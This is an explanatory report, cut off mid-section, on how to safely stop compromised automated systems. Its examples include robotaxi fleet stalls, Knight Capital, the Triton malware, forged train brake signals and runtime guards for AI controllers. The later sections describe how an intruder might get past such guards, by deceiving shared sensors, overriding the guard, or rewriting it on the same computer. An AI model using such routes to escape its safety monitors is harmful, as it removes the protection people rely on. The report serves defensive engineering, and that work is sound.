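On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day but sent so many requests that a backlog built up.

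Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest.

Waymo points out that the number of stops includes some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars, since there were almost two long stops per car on average. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with the 64 or so that the percentage implies.

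Even so, the effect on emergency services was serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. The city received reports of 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

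City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on this hotline, so the dispatchers and the cars were waiting because of the same overload.

Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m., almost an hour after the requests had begun to far exceed normal levels, but SFMTA received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Although the suspension stopped new trips, it did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or return to their depots through darkened junctions. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that he did not think the cars' software had failed.

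### What a deliberate stop would add

Waymo could tell its San Francisco cars to pull over, and nearly all of them eventually moved without anyone touching them. An operator who stops a fleet because an intruder has altered its software can't count on the cars to respond to commands or move without manual help. If all 829 cars had needed manual retrieval, crews would have had to collect about 13 times as many as they did that day.

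Waymo would also have far too few remote staff. If each stopped car needed five minutes from one of its 70 or so remote assistants, they would take about an hour to deal with 829 cars, and more than five hours to deal with the 4,488 in Waymo's November recall. The last cars in the queue would block the road for most of that time. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Reuters that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

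Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about broken traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. These changes address the failure that occurred, but they would help less against an intruder, who could stop the cars for a reason nobody had prepared for, or wait for a blackout or earthquake and stop them then. A better general defence is to give each car a way to leave the traffic lane that works without remote help or the compromised part of its software.

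### Wuhan and the lost connection

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the first stops at 8.57 p.m. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. Singh notes in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped.

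Police reported no injuries, but some of the stopped cars were on elevated roads and ring roads, and other vehicles hit a few of them from behind. The doors still opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic, and staying in the car was not clearly safe either.

Passengers also had very different experiences of the emergency button. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger reached customer service within seconds, learned of a network fault, and got out. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, describes another who spent almost two hours on an elevated road. Neither the button nor the back-seat telephone brought effective help, and traffic police eventually rescued the passenger.

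The cause is still in dispute. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", customer service blamed the network, and people in the industry suggested that a safety self-check had made the cars stop. 凤凰网科技 reported as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy". Baidu had published no explanation by early September. These accounts could all be partly true, since a network fault could trigger a safety check, and the police might reasonably call the result a system failure.

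If lost contact was the cause, an attacker could block the roads by interrupting the connection and triggering the cars' own safety response, without breaking into any car or forging a stop command. A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June, would require self-driving cars to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance by themselves. That seems right for most cases, because a car that can see the road can usually drive to a safer place without help. If the cause was something else, the Wuhan incident is still evidence that a single fault can stop many cars within a short time, but engineers can learn less from it about what to fix.

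The stop also lasted much longer for Baidu than for the passengers. Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day, and when it resumed in August, it covered only some outlying districts. China also suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). An operator who expects a pause of a few minutes to turn into four months may wait too long to order a necessary stop.

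### The cost of stopping late

In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital showed how expensive it can be to hesitate before switching a system off. Its order-routing program followed fixed rules and had no intruder in it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the details.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old function on, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting on 1 August 2012, the eighth server ran the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares the function had already traded. Without that count, the server could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

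The program made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed unusual positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average rate of about $148 million a minute, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the trading in roughly a second.

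Knight also had no procedure for halting the program, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. A technician who suspects an intruder could easily make a similar mistake by restoring an older, more vulnerable version of a program while it still controls equipment.

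### Why halting a trading program isn't the end

Knight still had the positions after it stopped sending orders. A firm that has bought shares gains or loses money as their price changes, whether or not its program is running. A firm that has sold short, meaning it sold shares it doesn't own, has to buy them later at whatever the price is then. Orders the program has already sent may also be waiting at an exchange, and the firm has to cancel them separately.

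If the shares Knight had bought fell by 1%, it would lose $35 million. If the shares it had sold short rose by 1%, it would lose another $31.5 million. The two positions partly protected it against a movement of the whole market, because a general fall would cause a loss on the first and a profit on the second, but they did not protect it against the effect of its own trades. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made up more than half of the trading. It had tended to push prices up where it bought and down where it sold, and it could expect them to move back.

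The final loss was about 7% of the combined value of the two positions. Stopping the program earlier would have left smaller positions to close, and probably less distorted prices. So a trading firm should usually halt a compromised program at once, but it also needs people or a separate system to cancel the remaining orders and close the positions. A program that buys one asset and sells another to reduce its risk is harder to halt safely, because a halt between the two trades leaves the firm with only one of them.

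### A rule for deciding

The operator of a compromised system can let it continue, stop it, or hand control to a fallback, and should choose the option with the least expected harm. A simple version of the comparison uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the system really is compromised.
- L is the harm if an intruder keeps control until the operator finds another way to end the attack.
- S is the harm from stopping.
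- F is the harm from running on the fallback, such as slower service.
- q is the chance that an intruder who controls the main system also controls the fallback.

The expected harms are then

**continuing: p × L**

**stopping: S**

**handing over: F + p × q × L**

Suppose a robotaxi operator suspects that an intruder controls its fleet. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an intruder would do 1,000 units of harm, stopping every car in its lane would do 100, and having a separate, simpler program park the cars would do 10. The intruder has a 5% chance of controlling the parking program too. If the operator thinks an attack is 50% likely, the expected harm is 500 from continuing, 100 from stopping, and about 35 from handing control to the parking program, so the operator should hand over control. Handing over becomes better than continuing once the chance of an attack exceeds about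 1%, so the operator shouldn't wait for proof.

A less independent fallback can make stopping the better choice. If q is 20% and an attack is 50% likely, handing over has an expected harm of 110, slightly more than stopping. A fallback's value depends at least as much on keeping intruders out of it as on how well it drives.

The formula assumes that the stop command works, which an intruder may prevent, and that someone can compare a delayed ambulance with a crash on a single scale. The probabilities will usually be guesses. The formula is still useful because it makes the operator estimate the harm of stopping, which a rule like "shut down if compromised" leaves out. The table gives the usual result for the six systems compared earlier, though circumstances can change it.

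| System | Usual first response | When a full stop becomes safe |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Stop | At once |
| Pacemaker | Hand over to basic pacing | When a clinic can support the patient's heart another way |
| Trading system | Stop new orders | When staff have cancelled the remaining orders and closed the positions |
| Car | Hand over to a simple program that parks, or brake in the lane if there is none | When the car is clear of traffic |
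| Aircraft | Hand over to the crew and a simpler control mode | After landing |
| Power grid | Disconnect the affected equipment in steps, with reserves ready | When other equipment has taken over the load |

S changes with time and place. Stopping a robotaxi does little harm in a depot but is dangerous on an elevated road, and a power station that the grid can spare at night may be essential on a cold evening. An operator who has time can often move the system to a place where stopping does little harm and switch it off there. An intruder can also choose to attack when a stop would do the most harm, as the attackers in Poland may have done by striking during snowstorms. Operators should therefore estimate S for their worst hour as well as for an ordinary one, and decide in advance who may order a stop in each.

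## Can the stop command itself fail or be attacked?

A stop can fail by leaving the machine running when the operator needs it stopped, or by shutting it down when it should have kept running. Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip, and an unnecessary one a false trip.

Protecting against one of these failures often makes the other more likely. If a factory puts a stop button on every wall, someone is always near one, but people will sometimes lean on a button by accident. A locked cover prevents such accidents but delays the stop by seconds in an emergency. Intruders can exploit either choice. The controllers at the smaller Polish heating plant carried out an intruder's stop command, while the operators of the Israeli refrigeration system could not intervene because an intruder had changed their password.

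### The Triton attack

The best-documented attack on a safety system took place in 2017 at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The intruders reached the plant's safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down in an emergency. Investigators named the intruders' malware Triton, after Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The intruders entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall by May 2017. Around 29 May they used stolen administrator credentials to get into an engineering workstation, from which they could reach the safety controllers.

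A physical key could have stopped the intruders there. The malware could install itself only while the controller's key switch was in the "program" position, according to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cyber security team. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in that mode. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), which uses another name for the same malware, says that it changed the copy of the controller's basic software in working memory because nothing could change the permanent copy.

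The malware stopped the plant twice. The first time, on 2 June, it accidentally shut down one safety controller, and the refinery was offline for a week. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The engineers blamed a mechanical fault, so the intruders had two more months in the network.

At 7.43 p.m. on 4 August, part of the plant shut down again. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. Idaho National Laboratory says that six controllers started the shutdown, while E&E News counts two emergency shutdown systems and at least six compromised controllers. Each controller has several processors that should run the same program. An internal check failed because the programs did not match, so the controllers put the plant into its safe state. The outage lasted ten days and cost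 about $938,000 in revenue.

The intruders probably did not intend the shutdown. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) call it inadvertent in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*. Their company, FireEye, investigated the attack and had earlier judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage, according to Security Affairs. That fits the evidence better than a plan to interrupt production, because the false trip drew attention to malware built to stay hidden in the controllers.

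A disabled safety system causes harm only if the process goes past its limits, so to cause an explosion the intruders would also have had to push it past one. Investigators concluded that the intruders had breached the ordinary controls as well, which might have let them do so. Julian Gutmanis, who according to E&E News led the investigation for the oil company Saudi Aramco, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions from high pressure and temperature. An American indictment, summarised by the U.S. Department of Justice, alleges that the malware gave an employee of a Russian state research institute and his co-conspirators the ability to damage the refinery and injure people nearby.

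The intruders changed the software on the safety controllers. They never showed that they could block a shutdown during a real emergency, and the two trips suggest that their malware was not yet reliable. But an operator couldn't have counted on the malware failing. If it had worked properly, the first sign of it might have been a dangerous process that didn't shut down automatically.

Staff at Petro Rabigh had a warning in June but took it for a fault, much as the owner of the Polish heating plant blamed its contractors eight years later. Operators who treat each false trip as a nuisance tend to restart quickly without investigating. As a result, the intruders at Petro Rabigh were well established by the time anyone looked for them. When the security team changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders had already changed the phone numbers on some accounts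 to capture the codes.

Miller and colleagues found the same attackers inside a second facility in 2019. The FBI has warned that safety systems from any manufacturer are likely to remain targets.

### How voting balances the two failures

A safety system often has several channels that each independently detect whether the process needs to stop, and it combines their results by a vote. The voting rule determines the balance between failing to stop the process when necessary and stopping it unnecessarily.

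Suppose that each channel has a 1% chance of failing to trip in an emergency and a 1% chance of tripping falsely over some period, and that the channels fail independently of each other. If either of two channels can stop the plant, the system misses an emergency only when both fail:

**0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%**

But a false trip in either channel now stops the plant, and the chance of at least one is

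**1 − 0.99² = 1.99%**

With three channels and a rule that two must agree, the system goes wrong when exactly two channels fail or all three do:

**3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%**

The same sum applies to missed trips and false trips, because both need at least two faulty channels.

| Voting rule | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
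| Either of two can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Triconex controllers use the two-of-three rule. Schneider Electric, which makes them, calls the rule an ideal balance for industrial safety systems in *Why triple modular redundancy matters in safety systems* (2022). On these numbers, the two-of-three rule misses three times as many emergencies as the either-of-two rule, but causes about 67 times fewer false trips.

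The choice between the either-of-two rule and the two-of-three rule depends on how much worse a missed trip is than a false one. Over a period with one real emergency, the either-of-two rule does less expected harm if a missed trip is more than 99 times as bad. The August outage at Petro Rabigh cost about $938,000, and 99 times that is roughly $93 million. A refinery explosion could cost more, even without counting deaths. But real emergencies are rare. If one occurs in only one period out of ten, the threshold rises to 990 times, so an owner can reasonably prefer the two-of-three rule.

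Real systems don't always match the voting calculation. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down after only one of three controllers failed, although the voting rule should have let it keep running. The calculation leaves out everything around the vote, such as wiring and how a controller reports its own faults.

### Why identical software defeats the vote

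Multiplying the chances is correct only if the channels fail independently. Failures from wear are roughly independent, but a single intrusion can compromise every channel that runs the same software. If it compromises all three, they all vote to keep the plant running, and the chance of a missed trip rises from 0.03% to 100%.

If a is the chance that an intruder has already done this, the overall chance of a missed trip is

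**a + (1 − a) × 0.0298%**

At a = 0.1%, the result is about 0.13%, more than four times the figure without an intruder. Adding a fourth or fifth channel with the same software could not bring it below 0.1%. At a = 1%, the result is 1.03%, so the owner has paid for three channels and gets slightly worse protection than the table shows for one channel. An intruder who wants to cause false trips benefits from the shared software in the same way.

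The check that exposed Triton has a similar weakness. It compares the processors with each other, so it misses a change that is identical in all of them. False meter readings that agree with each other get past a grid's state estimator for the same reason. E&E News attributes the discovery of Triton to glitches in the malware, so more careful programmers might have avoided detection by leaving all the processors in agreement.

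Channels with different software are harder to attack together. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of taking over each of three different designs, and success with one doesn't help with the others. The chance of taking over at least two is 2.8%, compared with 10% if all three channels use the same design. This is a much smaller gain than voting gives against random faults, and it disappears if one workstation or password controls all three. The owner also has to train staff and obtain updates for three products.

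The most independent channel may contain no software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when pressure overcomes its spring, and nobody can reprogram it over a network. It can still stick or corrode, and it protects against only one kind of danger, so plants use such valves alongside electronic systems.

### Signals that stop trains

Railways have the opposite problem, because some of their stop signals are too easy to send. A driver who sees an obstruction may need to stop every train nearby without knowing which trains are there. Poland's older radio-stop system lets the driver broadcast a signal that automatically brakes any train that receives it. Because the system can't check who sent the signal, drivers can send it quickly, but attackers can also forge it easily.

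In August 2023 someone halted trains in Poland by forging their stop command. A stopped train is usually safe, so a forged stop mainly causes delay. But the attack needed no access to any train's software, and it worked because the equipment did what its designers intended.

American freight trains accept unauthenticated brake commands too. A device at the rear of the train exchanges radio messages with another in the locomotive, so the driver can apply the brakes from the back as well as the front. CISA, the US cyber security agency, warned about this link in July 2025 and has since updated its warning, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025). The flaw, CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the protocol. An attacker could send brake commands that stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail.

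Each message contains a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, which lets the receiver detect when radio noise has garbled the message. The checksum doesn't protect against forgery, because anyone who knows how it is calculated can produce a correct one for a false message.

CISA knew of no public case of anyone exploiting the flaw, and an attacker would have to be near the train and could not do it over the internet. The American case therefore shows only that misuse is possible, whereas in Poland it actually happened. But the American flaw could have worse effects, because a train whose brakes fail has lost its safe state.

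The weakness is also hard to fix. Siemens, one of the affected manufacturers, says it plans no software fix because the problem is in the shared protocol. The railways' trade association is working on replacement equipment. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years.

The usual remedy is to give the sender and receiver a shared secret key. The sender uses it to calculate a code for each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. Each message also needs a number or time that never repeats, or an attacker could record a genuine stop command and play it back later.

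A key works well for the American link, because only two devices on one train need to share it. It works less well for the Polish radio-stop, because every driver needs to be able to stop every other train. Thousands of radios would need keys that all the others accept, and a thief with one radio could still send a valid stop. A radio with an expired key might also fail to stop a train in an emergency. Railways could reasonably accept some forged stops to avoid that, as long as a forged signal can only make a train brake normally, without damaging its brakes.

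### A stop command or a missing signal

An operator can stop a machine remotely by sending it a command. Alternatively, the operator can repeatedly send a "keep running" signal, often called a heartbeat, and the machine stops if the signal is missing for too long. Trains have used the second method since the nineteenth century. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so if the train breaks in two, the air escapes and both halves brake.

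Jamming affects the two methods in opposite ways.

| What happens | Stop sent as a command | Stop triggered by a missing signal |
|---|---|---|
| A jammer blocks the link | The machine keeps running and the operator can't stop it | The machine stops |
| An attacker forges a message | The machine stops | The machine keeps running after the operator stops sending |
| The operator's transmitter loses power | The machine keeps running | The machine stops |
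| An intruder controls the machine's software | The machine may ignore the command | The machine may ignore the silence |

Secret keys help the receiver detect forged messages under both methods, but they don't protect against jamming, because the receiver never gets a message to check. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which result of jamming would be less harmful, as when choosing between fail-safe and fail-operational designs.

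How long the machine waits without a signal before stopping also matters. Suppose a vehicle is sent ten signals a second, and the radio link loses 1% of them at random. If the vehicle stops after three losses in a row, the chance that any particular three are all lost is 0.01³, or one in a million. At 864,000 signals a day, it would make a false stop almost daily. If it waits for five losses, the chance falls to one in ten billion, or about one false stop in 32 years. However, the longer wait delays a real stop by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels another 6 metres.

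Real signal losses come in groups, for example when a vehicle enters a tunnel, so the rate of false stops would be higher. This is one reason silence should not always trigger the most abrupt stop. A car could slow down after half a second without a signal and look for somewhere to park if the silence continued. It could still obey a direct stop command whenever the link worked.

The source of the signal determines how many machines can stop together. A radio jammer affects only vehicles within its range. If every car in a fleet depends on a signal from the same company server, one server failure can stop the whole fleet, even across several cities. That may be what happened to Baidu's cars in Wuhan, if they stopped because they lost contact with the cloud.

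Neither method works if the intruder controls the only software that can respond to the command or the silence. The part of the machine that detects them has to be separate from the main software, preferably in hardware that an intruder cannot alter.

### Stops in the manufacturer's hands

The owner of a connected machine may not be the only one who can stop it. Manufacturers often keep remote access to their products so they can install updates and diagnose faults, and an update that changes the power system can also disable it.

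In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could receive updates over the air, while a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL could not. Yutong had access to its bus's control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

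The test showed that there was a route to the power system. Ruter does not report that anyone used it to stop the bus, and Thubron notes in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* that Ruter gave no evidence that Yutong had tried to control its buses.

Yutong calls remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It says updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. That conflicts with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. British officials seem closer to Ruter's view. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered a remote shutdown technically possible but had no evidence that it had happened.

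Yutong also told reporters that the connected unit has no link to the brakes or steering. Even if that is true, a bus would still stop running if it lost power.

The approval rule helps prevent mistakes and protects an operator as long as Yutong follows it. It would offer less protection against an intruder in the update system, who might be able to bypass the approval request. Experts working on Ruter's test found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the provider has since fixed them. So an operator has reason to worry about the connection even if it fully trusts the manufacturer.

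The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* describes a September 2026 audit in which the accounting and consulting firm EY assessed electric buses from seven suppliers for Movia, a Danish transit agency. Yutong says it received top marks on several measures, including compliance with United Nations rules on cyber security and software updates. Good compliance makes an outside attack less likely, but it doesn't show that an operator could keep the manufacturer out.

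Ruter chose to control the connection. The Yutong bus has only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so the bus is easy to isolate. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) says that the company can now monitor signals to the bus and delay them before they arrive. The delay lets staff examine an update first, although a harmful instruction may be hard to find in a large piece of software. It also holds back urgent security fixes.

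Removing the connection would be more certain but would take more work. If a mechanic needed half an hour to update each bus by hand, every update to Ruter's 300 or so Yutong buses would take about 150 hours. Some fleets already operate without remote updates. Singapore's transport authority said in late 2025 that its existing Yutong buses did not support them.

The political response has focused more on where the buses come from. In August 2026 Norway proposed limits on buying public buses from countries with which it has no formal security agreement, including China. Ruter says the risk comes from the technology that connects buses to the internet, not from the country that makes them. Movia also says that anyone with online access to an electric bus's software could in principle disable it. Both concerns have some basis. A foreign government might force a manufacturer in its country to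 misuse its access, but a buyer who considers only that risk could replace a Chinese bus with a European one that has the same kind of connection and no better protection.

Solar inverters have led to a similar debate, with more at stake because there are so many of them. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Many inverters connect to their manufacturer's servers for monitoring and updates. A household that loses its inverter can buy electricity from the grid, so one unwanted stop does little harm. But if a typical home system produces 5 kilowatts, stopping 400,000 of them at once would remove 2 gigawatts of supply, as much as the power stations in the earlier grid example produce, and the frequency would fall just as fast.

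Critics want grid companies or owners to control remote access to solar inverters, especially when the manufacturer is in a rival country. Manufacturers and some engineers answer that inverters need updates to fix security flaws, and that a grid sometimes needs to turn solar power down when there is too much of it. Both are good reasons to keep some remote control, but neither requires letting one company simultaneously stop every inverter it has sold. The attackers who reached Polish wind and solar farms in 2025 came in through badly protected firewalls, so shutting out manufacturers would have left that route open.

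Manufacturers could install updates in small batches over several days, so they could catch a harmful one before it reached most homes. But an intruder with full control of the servers might skip the batches. A limit inside each inverter, such as a random delay before it carries out a remote stop command, would be harder to bypass. If 400,000 inverters each waited a random time of up to an hour, the grid would lose about 33 megawatts a minute instead of 2 gigawatts at once, giving other generators time to replace the lost power.

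## How can an AI controller's commands be kept within safe limits?

Engineers can put a simpler system between an AI controller and the machine it operates to block dangerous commands. They call this runtime assurance because the system checks commands while the machine runs. This means they don't have to prove beforehand that the AI will always choose well, which would be extremely hard for a neural network that drives a car.

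### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a primary controller that performs well but that engineers may be unable to verify fully, such as a neural network or a human pilot. A backup controller does less but keeps the machine safe. A monitor decides which of them is in control, and the system repeats the same steps many times a second:

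1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in shortly after carrying it out.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the command. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while recovery is still possible. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second has not crashed yet, but no backup controller can prevent the crash. A monitor that only checked for collisions would therefore switch too late.

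F-16 fighters have a system of this kind to stop them flying into the ground. Such crashes are the leading cause of deaths in these aircraft, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). When the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. The manoeuvre is crude, but it works even if the pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn.

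Engineers normally verify the backup controller before using it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that step. The monitor can test each plan the backup controller produces and keep the last one that passed, to use if the next one fails. This allows the backup to be a neural network too, but it complicates the monitor, which is the part that has to be correct.

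Engineers must also decide whether the primary controller can regain control after an override. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design, in which the backup keeps control permanently, and proposes one that can return control to a neural network and retrain it during operation. Returning control is suitable if the network simply made an error. If an intruder caused the dangerous command, returning control gives the intruder another try, and retraining may let them influence what the network learns. But a permanent handover lets an intruder disable the AI by provoking a single override. A reasonable compromise is to return control automatically after one override and require a person's decision after several.

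### A guard for the brakes

A simple guard for a car shows what the monitor has to calculate. Suppose the car is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v. Its brakes slow it by b, and a time τ passes between the guard's decision and the moment the brakes take hold. Adding the distance covered during the delay, vτ, to the usual braking distance gives the distance d to the obstacle at which the guard has to override the AI controller:

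**d = v²/(2b) + vτ**

At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, that is

**20² / (2 × 5) + 20 × 0.5 = 40 + 10 = 50 m**

The limit rises with speed, reaching 105 metres at 30 metres per second. If the guard checks the distance ten times a second, a car moving at 20 metres per second can travel 2 metres between checks. A careful designer would therefore add a tenth of a second to τ, which raises the limit at that speed from 50 to 52 metres.

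Now suppose a deceived sensor overstates the distance by 15 metres. The guard still acts at a reading of 50 metres, but the true distance is 35. The car uses up 10 metres before the brakes take hold and has 25 left, so it hits the obstacle at

**√(20² − 2 × 5 × 25) = √150 ≈ 12 m/s**

That is about 44 km/h. Other wrong inputs can do similar damage, as the table shows for a car whose true speed is 20 metres per second.

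| What is wrong | True distance when the guard acts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 m | 0 |
| The distance sensor reads 15 m too far | 35 m | 12.2 m/s |
| The speed sensor reads 16 m/s | 33.6 m | 12.8 m/s |
| A wet road cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 50 m | 12.6 m/s |

The guard's program works perfectly in every row, but if it takes its distance from the same camera as the AI controller, anyone who deceives the AI also deceives the guard. The guard needs a trustworthy sensor of its own, such as a radar whose wiring does not pass through the AI's computer, and it should act on the shorter of the two distances. An attacker who wants to cause a crash then has to make both sensors read too long. This also leads to more false stops, because an attacker can trigger the brakes by making either sensor read too short. Designers could instead add a fixed margin to the distance, but a margin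 of 15 metres is not enough if an attacker can cause an error of 30 metres.

The formula also assumes the obstacle is standing still. Many drivers keep a two-second gap from the car ahead, which is 40 metres at this speed, so the guard would brake constantly in normal traffic. A usable guard has to measure the other car's speed, and an attacker can try to falsify that reading too.

### Flight tests on a fighter jet

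Singletary and colleagues tested a more elaborate guard, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. They ran 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break its limits, as a faulty or compromised AI might.

Guardrails repeatedly calculates what would happen if its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began immediately. It takes the smallest safety margin in that predicted flight and uses it to mix two commands:

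**command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command**

The value of λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 when the margin disappears. Suppose the pilot orders a roll of 40 degrees a second towards forbidden airspace and the backup orders 10 degrees a second away from it. At λ = 0.5, the aircraft rolls towards the boundary at 15 degrees a second. At 0.8 the commands cancel out, and at 0.9 the aircraft rolls away at 5 degrees a second.

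In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between those limits. In another test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll across a boundary, but the aircraft kept flying alongside it. One test combined limits on position, altitude and acceleration, and the pilot tried to break them several times in ten minutes.

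Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the load on the pilot went outside the set range of 0.2 to 4 g (1 g is normal gravity) by fractions of a g. The software had kept its commands within the limits, but the aircraft did not respond exactly as the software's model predicted. That model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the model, so designers have to leave a margin between each limit and the point of real danger.

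Fourteen successes are also a small sample. A system that failed in 19% of such tests would still pass 14 in a row about one time in 20. Independent tests would also help because Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology. Still, a test on a real aircraft with a pilot trying to defeat the system is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

Two design choices that suit a human pilot would be risky with an AI. Guardrails left the pilot some control near the altitude limits, so the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot kept pushing towards the lower limit. A stricter setting would reduce the bobbing, and there is little reason to preserve a compromised AI's influence. The pilot could also take over from Guardrails, and one test ended that way. If an AI controller had the same power, an intruder could use it to switch off Guardrails first.

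A guard also enforces only the limits someone has given it. A compromised robotaxi could stay in its lane, keep a safe distance from other cars and still take its passenger to the wrong place. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested faulty high-level driving commands and concluded that checks on the vehicle's immediate safety were not enough to ensure that it carried out its mission correctly. A small additional test, with 36 runs for each method, used commands from a neural network. Preventing a wrong destination requires a second set of limits on where the car may go, and a trustworthy record of where the passenger asked to go.

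### Keeping an intruder out of the guard

A guard on the same computer as the AI controller is no use if an intruder in the AI can rewrite the guard. The US military's research agency, DARPA, worked on this problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). It used formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to software, on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

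*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team, professional hackers working for the programme, first attacked the original vehicles. They had six weeks and full access to documents and source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

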